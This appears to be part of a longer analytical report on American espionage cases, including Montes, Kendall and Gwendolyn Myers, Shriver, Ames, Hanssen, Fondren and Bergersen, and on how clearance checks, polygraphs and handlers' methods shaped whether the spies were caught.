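| March 1980 | FBI investigation for the Justice Department | Entirely favourable reports | Eligible for Top Secret and SCI; Cuba had not yet approached her |
| August 1985 | DIA interview and record checks | Nothing they thought disqualifying | Interim Top Secret clearance |
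| February 1986 | Request for early SCI access | A clean investigation, now about five years old | Access before the new investigation was complete |
| June 1986 | Background investigation | A false claim to a master's degree, doubts about her trustworthiness, open criticism of American policy | SCI access confirmed |
| September 1991 | Reinvestigation | She admitted giving false information in 1985 | Access renewed |
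| 1994 | Polygraph | She passed | No action |
| November 1996 | Interview after a colleague's report | Satisfactory answers | No action |
| Late 1996 to March 1997 | Reinvestigation | No concerns | Access renewed |

In 1985 the DIA did not give applicants a polygraph or psychological tests, and Montes knew when she applied that she would not be polygraphed. The agency was short of analysts on El Salvador, so her new office asked for her to get early access to SCI. Security staff agreed, partly because of the FBI's 1980 investigation of her, which was accurate when it was done but predated her recruitment.

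In 1986, investigators learned that Montes had claimed a degree that Johns Hopkins had not awarded because she still owed the university money. A Justice Department official had also suggested that she was disloyal because of her views on Nicaragua. DIA officials could not agree whether her case was a security or a personnel matter, and they took no formal action, although she was still on probation and easy to dismiss. When an investigator asked about her loyalty, she replied that a citizen had the right to criticise government policy.

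Her answer was correct. Thousands of loyal people held the same opinions, so her politics were a poor warning sign. Her colleagues knew her views and did not think them extreme. Montes learned from the interview to be more careful about what she said, so the question inadvertently made her harder to notice.

The false statements were better evidence, and by 1991 Montes had admitted another. In her 1985 application she had misdated an episode to 1979, when it had happened in 1982, while she was a federal employee. The published review redacts the episode, but the surrounding text suggests it was drug use. A DIA reviewer said she seemed inclined to "twist the truth" and that her honesty was still some cause for concern, but decided against action because the lie was six years old. Five months later Montes requested her own security file under privacy law, photographed the investigative reports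 and passed them to Cuba. The Cubans were more interested in learning that employees could request their files than in what the reports contained.

Montes took a DIA polygraph in 1994 and passed. Examiners were allowed to ask about espionage and unauthorised contact with foreign governments, which covered what she was doing. She later told investigators that the Cubans had taught her to beat the machine by tensing her sphincter muscles, but nobody has shown that she passed because of this technique rather than her own composure.

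In 1996 a colleague came nearer to exposing Montes than anyone had before. That February, Cuban fighters shot down two aircraft flown by Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. The colleague suspected that Cuban intelligence had arranged events around the shootdown to influence American opinion, and that Montes had a part in it. A DIA agent interviewed her that November. She was tense until she realised what the questions were about, then relaxed and answered them well. Others confirmed her account of a meeting she had arranged, and the agent could not substantiate the complaint.

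The lead that exposed Montes came from outside the clearance system. The FBI had spent years looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, who investigators at first thought most likely worked at the CIA. It had not yet reached the Defense Department on its list when DIA agents noticed in September 2000 that Montes fitted the profile, and they made their case to the FBI in October. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001, sooner than it would have liked, because she had just joined a team that would support the bombing of Afghanistan and the DIA's director wanted her gone before it began. A Pentagon counterintelligence official told the reviewers that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

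Montes pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 25 years in prison. Spyscape's *Spy on the Lam* records her release in early 2023. Velazquez, who is accused of recruiting her, had meanwhile held a Secret clearance at the Department of Transportation and a Top Secret one at the U.S. Agency for International Development. Velazquez resigned in June 2002, after the press reported that Montes was cooperating, and settled in Sweden, whose extradition treaty with the United States does not cover espionage.

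### Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers

Cuba had used a similar method some years earlier. Kendall Myers taught on contract at the State Department's training school for diplomats, where he heard a Cuban official speak. The official invited him to Cuba, and he spent two weeks there in December 1978. His diary of the trip was full of admiration for the revolution. About six months later the official visited Myers and his future wife, Gwendolyn, at their home in South Dakota, and both agreed to serve Cuba.

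Prosecutors said that the Cubans told Myers to seek a job at the State Department or the CIA, the kind of direction that Montes denied receiving. He applied unsuccessfully to the CIA in 1981, then went back to the State Department's school. The department gave him a Top Secret clearance in 1985 and SCI access in 1999, and he ended his career in 2007 as a senior analyst of European affairs in its intelligence bureau. During his last year or so there, he looked at more than 200 intelligence reports about Cuba, which was not his subject. For 16 years, Montes had avoided the risk of looking at reports outside her subject.

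Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers were paid little beyond expenses. In 2009 the FBI sent an agent to pose as a Cuban officer, and the Myerses, by then retired, talked freely to him about their work. They also told him about medals and about an evening with Castro during a secret visit in 1995. Kendall received a life sentence and Gwendolyn 81 months.

Victor Manuel Rocha, a former American ambassador to Bolivia, pleaded guilty in 2024 and admitted that he had been Cuba's secret agent since 1973. In a complaint filed in May 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) argues that officials would not have recommended him for citizenship had he told the truth about this. Rocha was therefore an agent before he became an American citizen, and he had already deceived officials before every later check.

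### Glenn Shriver

Shriver, a young man from Michigan, had studied in Shanghai and was living there in 2004 when he answered an advertisement for someone to write about politics. A woman who called herself Amanda paid him $120 for an essay on US-China relations over Taiwan and North Korea. She praised it and introduced him to two men, both Chinese intelligence officers, who talked of friendship before suggesting that he apply for US government jobs.

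The opening resembles the one Velazquez used, with a small, harmless writing task followed by an introduction. After that the Chinese officers relied on money. They gave Shriver $10,000 after he failed the entrance exam for the American diplomatic service in 2005, and $20,000 after he failed it again in 2006. In 2007 he applied to the CIA's clandestine service, asked for $40,000 and got it. He had met the officers about twenty times by 2010.

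The CIA called Shriver in for final screening that year. On his security form he had denied any contact with a foreign government or its intelligence service, and he had left out the trip on which he collected the $40,000. He repeated these lies in interviews. The FBI arrested him in June 2010 as he tried to fly from Detroit to South Korea. He had never held a clearance or passed on a secret, but he pleaded guilty to conspiracy and was sentenced to four years in prison.

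### Why Shriver failed and Montes did not

Shriver had far more to hide than Montes. Security questionnaires cover foreign contacts, foreign travel and money, and a truthful answer on any of the three would have ended his application. Montes had an American friend, a few train journeys and a holiday in Spain that she could prove with a photograph. She had no unexplained income, and the only visible trace of her recruitment was a set of opinions that most of her class shared.

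The CIA also interviewed Shriver before deciding whether to hire him, while the DIA let Montes start on an interim clearance and finished investigating her nine months later. By then she had a supervisor who needed her and a record of good work. The doubts that surfaced in 1986 might have led officials to reject an applicant, but they were not enough to make them remove a colleague. Earlier screening might still have missed her, since she later passed the polygraph that the DIA had not required at the start.

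Some of the difference may lie in the handlers' methods. Shriver's handlers paid him for each application, whether or not he was any good at deception, and gave him no political cause to defend. The Cubans chose people who already agreed with them and then trained them. Yet the CIA also rejected Myers, and the Naval Investigative Service turned Montes down in 1985. The reasons for those two rejections are not public, so neither shows that vetting worked.

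Prosecutors also left open whether the CIA's interviews exposed Shriver or the agency already knew about his Chinese contacts when it invited him in. If it knew, he was caught through a counterintelligence lead, as Montes eventually was, and the screening only gave him the chance to lie on the record. One failed applicant cannot show whether screening catches people who have already been recruited, particularly as any others who passed and were never discovered would be missing from the comparison.

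## Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen: volunteers whom the KGB kept for years

Montes, Myers and Shriver dealt with foreign officers before American investigators cleared or rejected them. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI had already worked in intelligence for years when each wrote to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, less than six months apart in 1985. Both volunteered, so the KGB's work began with handling them. Victor Cherkashin, the head of counterintelligence in the KGB's office at the Soviet Embassy in Washington, was involved in both cases.

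### A sale that Ames meant to make once

The main public source on Ames is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), which draws on his debriefings and on a 450-page report by the CIA's inspector general. Ames's father had worked for the CIA, and Ames took his first summer job there in 1957. In 1962 he passed a polygraph, and investigators found nothing against him in police or credit records. A psychological assessment before his training as a case officer placed him near the bottom for the qualities the job needed. He was poor at recruiting agents but good at managing those others had found.

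He also drank. After a traffic accident in Mexico City he was too drunk to recognise the embassy officer who had come to help him. A supervisor there recommended that he have an alcohol assessment, but his next managers at headquarters never heard about it. In September 1983 he became chief of the branch that checked the security of the CIA's Soviet sources, which gave him access to the agency's operations against Soviet intelligence officers worldwide.

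Ames's first marriage was ending, and he agreed to pay off $33,350 in credit card and other debts and to give his wife another $12,600 in instalments. He was living with Rosario Casas, a Colombian diplomat whom the CIA had paid as a source in Mexico, and they wanted a house and children. Ames later told the committee's chairman, Dennis DeConcini, that his situation had not been "truly desperate" but had put him under great pressure. His case fits Charney's point that the crisis may look minor to everyone else. Over the winter of 1984 to 1985 Ames began to think about espionage, and by April he had a plan for what he called a scam.

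The CIA had authorised Ames to meet Soviet diplomats under a false name and judge whether any of them might become American agents, which gave him the opportunity to approach the KGB. On 16 April 1985 he went into the Soviet Embassy, asked for Sergey Chuvakhin, an arms control specialist he was supposed to be assessing, and handed the duty officer an envelope addressed to the senior KGB officer there. The note inside described two or three Soviets who had offered their services to the CIA. The agency believed that the KGB had sent them, so Ames thought he was telling the KGB almost nothing new. He added a page from a CIA directory with his real name highlighted and asked for $50,000, but did not propose another meeting.

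A month later a KGB officer took Ames into a private room at the embassy and passed him a note agreeing to pay and proposing to keep using Chuvakhin as a go-between. Ames collected the cash on 17 May and, by his own account, thought his dealings with the KGB were over. But the KGB had left him an easy way to resume them, since he could have lunch with Chuvakhin, a diplomat the CIA already wanted him to meet.

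### Who brought up the names

On 13 June 1985 Ames gave Chuvakhin five to seven pounds of CIA messages that identified more than ten of the most important Soviet sources working for the CIA and the FBI. He had carried the messages out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that guards no longer inspected packages.

According to Cherkashin, his concern for Ames's safety led Ames to name the CIA's sources inside the KGB. Any of those sources might hear about Ames and report him, so the KGB could protect him only if it knew who they were. Burkett's reading of the case follows Cherkashin's account.

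Ames told his debriefers something different. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, he said he handed over the documents without any prompting from the KGB or promise of more money, though he admitted wanting to remove the KGB officers best placed to expose him. Both men give the same reason for the handover but disagree about who raised it.

Cherkashin was describing his own greatest success as a handler, and his account makes his skill the turning point. Ames had less reason to slant his version, since blaming a clever KGB officer would have made him look better. But his memory of those weeks was poor. He said he had been almost in a state of shock after realising what he had done, and compared himself to a sleepwalker. He also recalled thinking that the KGB would give him as much money as he could ever use. An FBI official added that Ames, looking back, thought he had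 left his first letter open-ended so that the KGB would expect more.

A conversation like the one Cherkashin describes may well have taken place, but Ames ran the CIA branch that worried about this danger, so he hardly needed a KGB officer to point it out. Hanssen had no handler when he wrote his first letter, yet in it he named KGB officers who were working for the FBI and presented them as risks to his own security.

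### How the KGB protected a source it had endangered

The KGB moved unusually fast to arrest the people Ames had named. This endangered him, because the CIA could tell from the sudden run of losses that something was wrong. Ames said his handlers apologised and explained that the political leadership had felt it had little choice. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that his disclosures led to the execution of ten sources.

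The KGB then tried to hide the cause of the losses. Its officers spread word within their own service that Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA employee who had also sold secrets to Moscow, was mainly to blame. The KGB had one arrested man contact someone in the United States as if he were free. In June 1988 a KGB officer fed the CIA a story that five of the lost cases had failed through careless methods, and CIA analysts spent much of the next two years on it. The case of Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard who confessed in 1986 to a relationship with the KGB in Moscow, also distracted the analysts, without any help from Ames's handlers. Ames wrote to the KGB that this case would draw attention away from his own.

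None of this deception required telling Ames anything. A handler could keep a promise of protection only because a large service could plant stories and control prisoners.

### Lunches, cash and a man called Vlad

Between October and December 1985 the KGB told Ames that it had set aside $2 million for him, on top of his regular payments. He said he had not asked for it, and that the promise "sealed his cooperation". The money stayed in Moscow, so he had a reason to remain on good terms with the KGB.

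Chuvakhin brought Ames between $20,000 and $50,000 in cash at their lunches. The FBI eventually counted more than 14 meetings between May 1985 and July 1986. The CIA and the FBI knew about the lunches because Ames was officially trying to recruit Chuvakhin. Ames had to make the case look promising enough to continue but dull enough that no colleague would want to take it over. He stopped filing written reports in July 1985. The FBI asked the CIA for them two or three times, then stopped asking.

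Ames repeated the arrangement in Rome, where he served from 1986 to 1989 and pretended to be developing another Soviet diplomat, Aleksey Khrenkov. Three times, Ames crouched in the car with a hat over his face while Khrenkov drove him into a Soviet compound to see a KGB officer from Moscow, whom Ames knew as Vlad. Ames and Vlad talked for three or four hours about Ames's information and their future meetings. Ames often drank heavily before and during these sessions. The Rome job gave him less access to CIA operations than his old one, but he said the KGB never suggested that he change jobs.

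In 1989, before Ames returned to Washington, the KGB told him that it had paid him about $1.8 million and was holding another $900,000 for him. CIA officials later guessed that the payments of that period were meant to keep him spying after the move. The KGB also replaced the lunches with dead drops, hidden places where one side leaves a package for the other to collect without meeting. A chalk mark on a mailbox signaled to the Russians that a package was waiting. Ames was to meet a KGB officer in person only abroad, at least once a year.

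Ames disliked the new system of dead drops. The drops held less paper and cash than a shopping bag, and he complained in a letter that it had been easier "to simply hand over cables". Twice he missed a meeting in Vienna because he confused the place, once by going to Zurich. In June 1992 he wrote that his most immediate need was money and suggested one of the drops could hold up to $100,000.

The letters recovered from Ames's computer are mostly about cash, access and delivery. They contain little about what Vlad offered him as a person over their long evenings in Rome. Money was clearly a continuing motive, which counts against Burkett's argument that a debt explains only the start of espionage. Ames had paid off the original debt years earlier, but he and Rosario kept finding new ways to spend, and by 1992 he was selling investments to meet ordinary expenses.

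### What colleagues, banks and the polygraph recorded

Between April 1985 and November 1993, Ames spent at least $1,397,300, while his CIA take-home pay was $336,164. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house in Arlington and bought two Jaguars within about three years. Colleagues in Rome talked openly about his spending, and one knew of telephone bills of $5,000 a month. Ames let them believe that his wife, Rosario, came from a rich family. Some of her friends had told investigators the same thing in 1984, but nobody had checked the claim in Colombia.

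Ames took his first polygraph as a spy on 2 May 1986. The test worried him so much that he later said he might never have begun spying if he had known it was coming. His reactions suggested deception when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. Ames said he worked on recruitment attempts himself and was nervous about being a target in Rome. The examiner accepted this, ran the questions again and passed him. When FBI specialists read the charts in 1993, they thought he had also reacted to questions about disclosing secrets.

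A colleague, whom the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence does not name, finally reported the money in November 1989. The colleague was close enough to the couple to know that Rosario's family was not wealthy, and also knew that Ames had had access to the lost cases. The CIA's one investigator on the matter found that the couple's house had no mortgage, and the Treasury reported two large cash deposits and a currency exchange. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the inquiry while he was away. When he returned, his superiors assigned him to other leads.

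The CIA reinvestigated Ames in 1991 and gave him another polygraph. Several colleagues told investigators that they distrusted him or that his salary could not explain his way of life. One said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then withdrew the remark because Ames did not fit the profile. The security office received these interviews on 12 April, the day of the polygraph, but nobody gave them to the examiner.

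Ames showed no reaction that day when the examiner asked if he worked for a foreign service. He did react to a question about hiding contacts with foreigners, and he kept reacting for several hours. The examiner stopped and called the test incomplete. Four days later a different examiner passed him. The first examiner wrote in the file that he didn't think Ames was a spy but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

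Ames said that the KGB never trained him to beat the polygraph, but told him to relax because he had nothing to fear. Passing in 1986 had already given him confidence. Former examiners told the inspector general that both of his tests were invalid because the examiners had been too friendly, which left Ames with little fear of detection and less to react to. The KGB's reassurance may also have reduced his fear.

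He had also prepared for questions about the house with a notarised letter describing the purchase money as a gift from his mother-in-law, but no one ever asked to see it. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of Investigation* (1994) blamed the failure of the CIA's counterintelligence investigators and its polygraph and security staff to coordinate. It also found the agency too tolerant of mediocre work and bad behaviour.

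In the summer of 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on thin evidence, that Rosario's relatives were well connected and financially stable, and the inquiry into Ames paused. By then a joint CIA and FBI team had listed 198 employees with access to the lost cases and picked out 29, including Ames. In 1992 the team obtained his bank and credit card records and found that many of his deposits matched the dates of his lunches with Chuvakhin, the approved meetings that had hidden his spying. The FBI followed him for most of 1993 and arrested him on 21 February 1994, before he could leave for a conference in Moscow.

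### Hanssen writes to Cherkashin

Hanssen began by mailing an envelope on 1 October 1985 to the Virginia home of a KGB officer, Viktor Degtyar, with a second envelope inside for Cherkashin. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*, sworn by the FBI agent Stefan Pluta in 2001, quotes this letter and many that followed. Pluta chose his extracts to obtain an arrest warrant. His sources included KGB files, former KGB officers and a memory card from Hanssen's briefcase, so the letters are good evidence of what each side wrote, but weaker evidence of what either side felt.

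Hanssen did not give his name. He asked for $100,000, promised documents, and identified three KGB officers who were working for the FBI: Valeriy Martynov, Sergey Motorin and Boris Yuzhin. Ames had named the same three in June. The Soviet authorities executed Martynov and Motorin and imprisoned Yuzhin.

The KGB left $50,000 under a footbridge that Hanssen had chosen, in a park less than five minutes' walk from his house. He had also invented a code for dates and times, in which the sender added six to the month, day and hour and the reader subtracted it. Hanssen was the first to use flattery in the correspondence. He thanked Cherkashin for his courage and said he would not have written had he not heard how highly Cherkashin's colleagues regarded him.

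When the KGB proposed its own procedures, Hanssen refused most of them. "I will not meet abroad or here," he wrote in September 1987, and he told the KGB to accept his terms or lose him. The following year he explained that he was safer if his handlers knew little about him. Someone inside the KGB might one day sell its secrets, but that person could not betray him without knowing his name. The KGB suggested a personal meeting at least twice, in 1988 and 1989, without success.

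Unlike Montes, who had chosen what to report and left security to the Cubans, Hanssen controlled his own security and let the KGB ask for whatever it wanted. His handlers therefore had less to do for him than Ames's had, and they did not always do it well. In July 1986 they put the package under the wrong corner of the bridge, and a KGB officer had to apologise over a public telephone while pretending to discuss the sale of a used car. After finding nothing at a drop, Hanssen wrote, "Empty sites bother me." In 1988 the KGB could not read his diskettes until he explained how he had hidden the text.

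### Thanks, verse and lists of questions

The KGB kept sending Hanssen money and compliments. Its letters addressed him as "Dear Friend", capitalised "You" and "Your", and closed with "Your friends". The same package usually included a list of questions.

| Date | Personal message | Payment in the package | What the KGB asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1988 | Thanks from the KGB's chairman | $25,000 | More about a valuable source and the agent network in New York |
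| September 1988 | Gratitude from the chairman | A diamond worth $24,720 | Technical operations in the Soviet Union, allies' sources, missile technology |
| December 1989 | Christmas greetings | $38,000 | Details of several technical operations |
| May 1990 | Congratulations on a promotion; he should take his time | None listed | Leads to people the KGB might recruit |
| April 1991 | Good wishes for his family; a few lines of verse on busy lives | $10,000 | American plans for unrest in the Soviet Union |
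| July 1991 | Praise for his sense of humour and sharp mind | $12,000 | Technical, operational and recruitment matters |
| October 1991 | A joke that he should open a fortune-telling agency | $12,000 | A report on Soviet knowledge of American spy satellites |

In its letter of July 1991, the KGB also promised that his security would come first if it ever conflicted with the KGB's wish to use his information. A year earlier it had asked him to mark sensitive items with advice on how far it could safely act on them. He had studied how services lose their agents, so this was probably more persuasive to him than praise. It also gave him something like the standing of a colleague.

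Hanssen was sometimes warm towards the KGB. In 1988 he wrote that its "thank you" had been "deeply appreciated", and in 1991 he called a payment of $40,000 too generous. He also apologised for missing pages. In October 1991 he suggested that the KGB approach an old friend, a military officer whose pride was wounded because he had just learned that he would not be promoted. Hanssen was now spotting potential recruits, which is normally a case officer's job.

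Hanssen was not easily fooled, though. When the Russians told him in 1999 that his savings in Moscow had grown to about $800,000, he replied that both sides knew such accounts existed only on paper, and warned them never to patronise him "at this level". He had said in 1985 that he had little use for more than $100,000, because he could not spend or bank it safely. Yet he accepted more than $600,000 in cash and diamonds, returned two diamonds for cash, and repeatedly proposed ways of moving money through Switzerland.

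The compliments may have pleased Hanssen, but they may not have been why he kept spying. He had delivered original documents before the KGB wrote him a friendly word, and the payments never stopped for long. The letters and the money arrived in the same plastic bag, so nobody can separate their effects. The correspondence does show that handlers could keep an important agent for six years, ask him hundreds of questions and get usable answers without seeing his face, which bears on how much of the job an AI could do. In April 1989 the KGB decorated several officers for the operation, although they had still not met him.

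### Eight years of silence

The last exchange of this first period was on 16 December 1991, the month the Soviet Union dissolved and a new Russian service, the SVR, took over the KGB's foreign work. Hanssen seemed to intend to continue. He told the KGB that a promotion had temporarily moved him away from Soviet matters, and proposed renting an office where he and his handlers could communicate directly by computer. Pluta records no further contact between them until 1999.

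The KGB had tried to prevent this. Its October letter, written after the failed coup in Moscow that August, assured Hanssen that events in the Soviet Union would not affect his security. He apparently did not believe it. In November 2000 he explained that he had kept quiet only "in times of extreme uncertainty", and he had earlier written that he hated uncertainty. Ames's arrest in 1994 would have given him another reason to wait.

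Figliuzzi, the former FBI counterintelligence chief, read the pause as a sign of misgivings. Hanssen's own letters suggest he was being cautious, but he was asking the SVR for money and attention, so he was unlikely to tell it that he had regretted helping. Both explanations could be true. Either way, he stopped when the correspondence no longer convinced him that he was safe.

Hanssen made the first move again in 1999, when he was the FBI's senior representative at the State Department's Office of Foreign Missions. He wrote to a senior SVR officer in Washington. The SVR replied with "sincere joy", enclosed $50,000 and guaranteed the financial help he needed. The guarantee suggests that he had mentioned money.

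The clearance system had not hindered Hanssen. He received a Top Secret clearance on the day he joined the FBI in January 1976 and access to SCI in 1980. Pluta lists the secrecy agreements he signed in 1981, 1982, 1983, 1984, 1985 and 1991. The list includes no polygraph or new investigation of his finances, but an agent seeking an arrest warrant had no need to mention either.

### An agent who hated silence

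After 1999 the SVR was slow to reply and sometimes didn't reply at all, and Hanssen's letters grew emotional. In March 2000 he wrote that he had come close to sacrificing himself and got silence in return. He called himself "insanely loyal" and asked the Russians to at least say goodbye after "a long and lonely time".

Some of this was an act. In the same letter he claimed to have decided on his course at 14, after reading Kim Philby's book, but Hanssen turned 14 in 1958 and Philby did not publish his memoir until 1968. He also wanted practical things from the Russians, chiefly a faster way to communicate, and reproaching them was one way to get those things. But he took real risks for an answer. On 26 December 2000 FBI agents saw him go three times to the park sign where the SVR was supposed to leave a mark. He shone a torch over the posts, found nothing, and walked away with his arms raised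 in apparent exasperation.

In its letter that summer, the SVR had made the same kind of appeal that Cherkashin says he made to Ames. It asked Hanssen about a special group that was searching for a Russian spy in the CIA and the FBI, and said it needed the information to take extra steps to protect him. This lends some support to Cherkashin's account, since it shows that Russian officers did use an agent's safety as a reason to ask for more. Hanssen complied in his own way, by checking FBI records for his name, his address and the place where he looked for signals.

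By then his refusal to give a name no longer protected him, because the FBI had obtained the KGB's material on the agent it called "B". This included the inner plastic bag from one of his packages, which had two of Hanssen's fingerprints on it. In January 2001 the bureau moved him to a newly created job at headquarters, where it could watch him. On 12 February it found $50,000 waiting for him at a drop in Virginia. Six days later, according to the FBI's *Robert Philip Hanssen Espionage Case* (2001), agents arrested him in a park in Vienna, Virginia, as he was leaving a package of classified documents.

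Investigators could match the dates of Ames's meetings with his bank deposits. Hanssen left them almost no meetings to trace, but he had communicated with his handlers on paper and diskette, and they had kept what he sent. Pluta counts only two telephone conversations between Hanssen and the KGB. Part of one, the August 1986 call about the used car, was on tape. Two FBI analysts who had worked with Hanssen for at least five years listened to the recording and recognised his voice.

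## James Fondren and Gregg Bergersen: paid advice for a buyer whose identity was hidden

James Fondren and Gregg Bergersen, two Defense Department officials, passed information to a friend, the Louisiana businessman Tai Shen Kuo. Kuo told them it was going to Taiwan, but he sent it to a Chinese government official. Ames and Hanssen, by contrast, knew that Moscow was paying them.

Kuo was born in Taipei, came to Louisiana in 1972 on a tennis scholarship and became an American citizen. According to *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a PERSEREC report (Herbig, 2017), he ran a restaurant and a furniture business before he began introducing American businessmen to powerful people in China. Through this work he met Lin Hong, whom press reports identify as a Chinese intelligence officer. Lin told Kuo what to collect and paid him about $50,000. Kuo was therefore Lin's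 agent and the two officials' handler.

### Opinion papers for a man in Hong Kong

The best source on Fondren is *United States of America v. James Wilbur Fondren, Jr* (Judge Faber, 2011), the appeal court opinion that upheld his conviction. The court had to take the evidence in the light most favourable to the government, and much of that evidence came from Kuo. Kuo had a reason to please the prosecutors. He was serving 188 months, and a court later cut his sentence to five years, partly because he had cooperated against Fondren.

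Fondren retired from the Air Force as a lieutenant colonel in May 1996 and started a national security consulting business. His first and only client was Kuo, whom he had met in the early 1990s while visiting his family in Houma, Louisiana. When Lin heard about the friendship, he asked Kuo to get Fondren to write "opinion papers" on subjects that Lin chose. Kuo described Lin to Fondren as a Hong Kong academic who studied North America, because he thought Fondren would be more willing to help someone in Hong Kong than someone in China. But he also said Lin was well connected and would pass Fondren's ideas to the central government in Beijing.

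According to Herbig, Fondren sold 30 papers between 1997 and 2008 for $800 to $1,500 each. The Department of Justice's *Defense Department Official Charged with Espionage Conspiracy* (2009) gives a lower range of $350 to $800 for the papers from November 2004 onwards, eight of which allegedly contained classified information. At those prices, Fondren would have earned at most $6,400 for the eight, whereas Ames collected at least $20,000 at a single lunch. According to Kuo, Fondren earned more for documents that looked more confidential. Fondren could therefore tell from the prices what the buyer wanted, without Kuo having to ask for a secret.

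In March 1999 Fondren went to China with Kuo at Lin's expense, and the three men played golf and took a scenic boat trip. Afterwards Lin sometimes emailed his requests directly to Fondren. The Department of Justice's *Defense Department Official Indicted on Espionage, False Statement Charges* reports that the two had exchanged more than 40 messages by November 2000.

Fondren returned to government in August 2001 as deputy director of the Washington office of Pacific Command, which runs American forces in the Asia-Pacific region. He again held a Top Secret clearance, as he had in the Air Force. He stopped corresponding with Lin but kept writing for Kuo. Kuo had been paying him by cheque, and Fondren had declared the income. Now Kuo paid in cash, and Fondren stopped declaring it. On Lin's instructions, Kuo also changed his story about the buyer and said he was collecting information for an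 invented Taiwanese general.

### What the 2001 check could have found

The alleged leaks of classified information began in 2004, so an investigator in 2001 would have found no espionage. But Fondren's ties to Lin were easier to see then than at any later time. His tax returns showed consulting income, and asking about its source would have led to one client with an office in China. Asking about his travel would have brought up the 1999 trip and who had paid for it. Fondren had also exchanged dozens of messages with a man he had been told had influence with the Chinese government. All of this would fall under foreign influence in today's adjudicative guidelines.

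Fondren might have kept his clearance if he had told the truth. Adjudicators give credit for prompt disclosure, and the agency could have made him end the consultancy before he started work. Kuo would then have had no reason to keep calling, or Fondren would have had to break an explicit promise in order to continue.

Neither Faber nor the Department of Justice describes what investigators asked in 2001 or what Fondren answered. Prosecutors did not charge him with lying on a security form, which Shriver had done, but the usual five-year limit on such a charge had passed by 2009. He may have hidden Lin, or mentioned a Hong Kong academic whom nobody looked into. Once he was at the Pentagon, the cash payments were too small to stand out in bank records.

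### The paper that convicted him

On 10 August 2007 two FBI agents visited Fondren on the pretext of needing his help with a sensitive matter at Pacific Command. Fondren brought up Kuo himself and described Kuo's business contacts in Taiwan and China, but did not mention the papers. The agents asked him to keep the conversation confidential. Two days later he emailed Kuo about the "strange visit", in case Kuo got one too.

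Kuo called on 22 September to ask for more papers, including one on meetings between Pacific Command and the Chinese military. On 29 October Fondren opened a classified report on his work computer and copied passages about the agenda. He put them into the paper and emailed it to Kuo from home on 3 November. The passages were classified Confidential, the level below Secret.

A grand jury charged Fondren on eight counts. The trial judge acquitted him on two, conspiracy and aiding an unregistered foreign agent. The jury acquitted him on two counts of passing classified information and one of lying to the FBI. It found him guilty of passing classified information in the November paper and of two lies to the FBI. The lies were his statements that his papers never contained classified material and that he had not given Kuo a draft of the National Military Strategy, which agents had found in Kuo's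 possession. He received 36 months in prison, although the sentencing guidelines suggested 63 to 78.

Herbig quotes the prosecutors' view that the papers were thinly disguised copies of classified reports. The verdict supports that view for one paper. Fondren's lawyer, Asa Hutchinson, told Minnick that the jury clearly had problems with Kuo's testimony (*Ex-PACOM Official Convicted of Spying for China; Ties with Taiwan Raise Eyebrows*, 2009).

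### A customer Bergersen was paid to serve

Gregg Bergersen worked at the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which manages American arms sales to other governments. He was responsible for Po Sheng, a programme to modernise the Taiwanese military's communications, and held a Top Secret clearance with access to SCI. He was 51 and, according to Lewis (2008) in the New York Times, worried about how to earn a lot of money after he left the government. Kuo, who met him at a party in 2006, led him to expect a job or a share in a company that would sell American defence technology to Taiwan.

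The Taiwan false flag suited Bergersen's work, and most of what he could check about it was true. His agency supplied Taiwan openly, and Kuo had been born there, knew officials in its defence ministry and was trying to win subcontracts on Po Sheng. Bergersen could tell himself that he was helping an approved customer learn about its own purchases.

The FBI agent Frances Hourihan, in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, traces what followed from recordings, emails and secret searches.

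| Date in 2007 | What Bergersen received | What Kuo obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, Virginia | Nothing recorded | Remarks about American and Taiwanese communications security, some of them classified |
| 6 to 9 April, Las Vegas | Poker money from Kuo's wallet, a show and a concert | Ten unclassified Defense Department publications |
| 21 May, near Charleston | Nothing recorded | Papers on a military computer network, some marked for limited distribution |
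| 14 July, Virginia | A half-inch fold of banknotes with a $100 note on the outside | Notes from a Secret list of arms sales planned for Taiwan |
| 10 September, Virginia | An evening on which Kuo said he spent $710 | A conference summary with Secret passages |

Kuo's requests grew out of earlier ones. In May he reminded Bergersen that a document Bergersen had supplied was partly blacked out, and asked for a clean copy. In July he reminded Bergersen of a promise to provide five years of Taiwan sales figures, a subject Lin had also been asking Kuo about. Bergersen first said the figures were hard to get, then telephoned to say he had them and that "it's all classified", and Kuo thanked him repeatedly.

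Four days later, as they drove to the airport, Kuo put the banknotes in Bergersen's shirt pocket. Bergersen said that he was very reluctant to share the information and could go to jail, but that Kuo could take all the notes he wanted. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Department Official Pleads Guilty to Espionage Charge Involving China* (2008), Bergersen had cut the title and classification markings off the document and pointed this out to Kuo. They stopped at a hotel restaurant, where Kuo spent about an hour copying the document almost word for word while Bergersen went out to the car. Bergersen may have found it easier to let Kuo take notes than to give him the document.

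Kuo was less of a friend to Bergersen than he seemed. He appears to have recorded their conversations, and in September he used an insulting name for Bergersen when he told his courier, Yu Xin Kang, what the evening had cost.

Bergersen hid the cash. When his wife found some of it in his wallet, he told her he had won it gambling, and she took half. He turned down Kuo's offer to replace what she took and said he did not want to deposit the money because that would leave a record.

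Bergersen pleaded guilty in March 2008 to conspiring to disclose national defence information to a person not entitled to it, and was sentenced to 57 months in prison. Kuo pleaded guilty to the more serious offence of conspiring to deliver such information to a foreign government. This difference is consistent with Hourihan's statement that Bergersen did not know Kuo was working for China.

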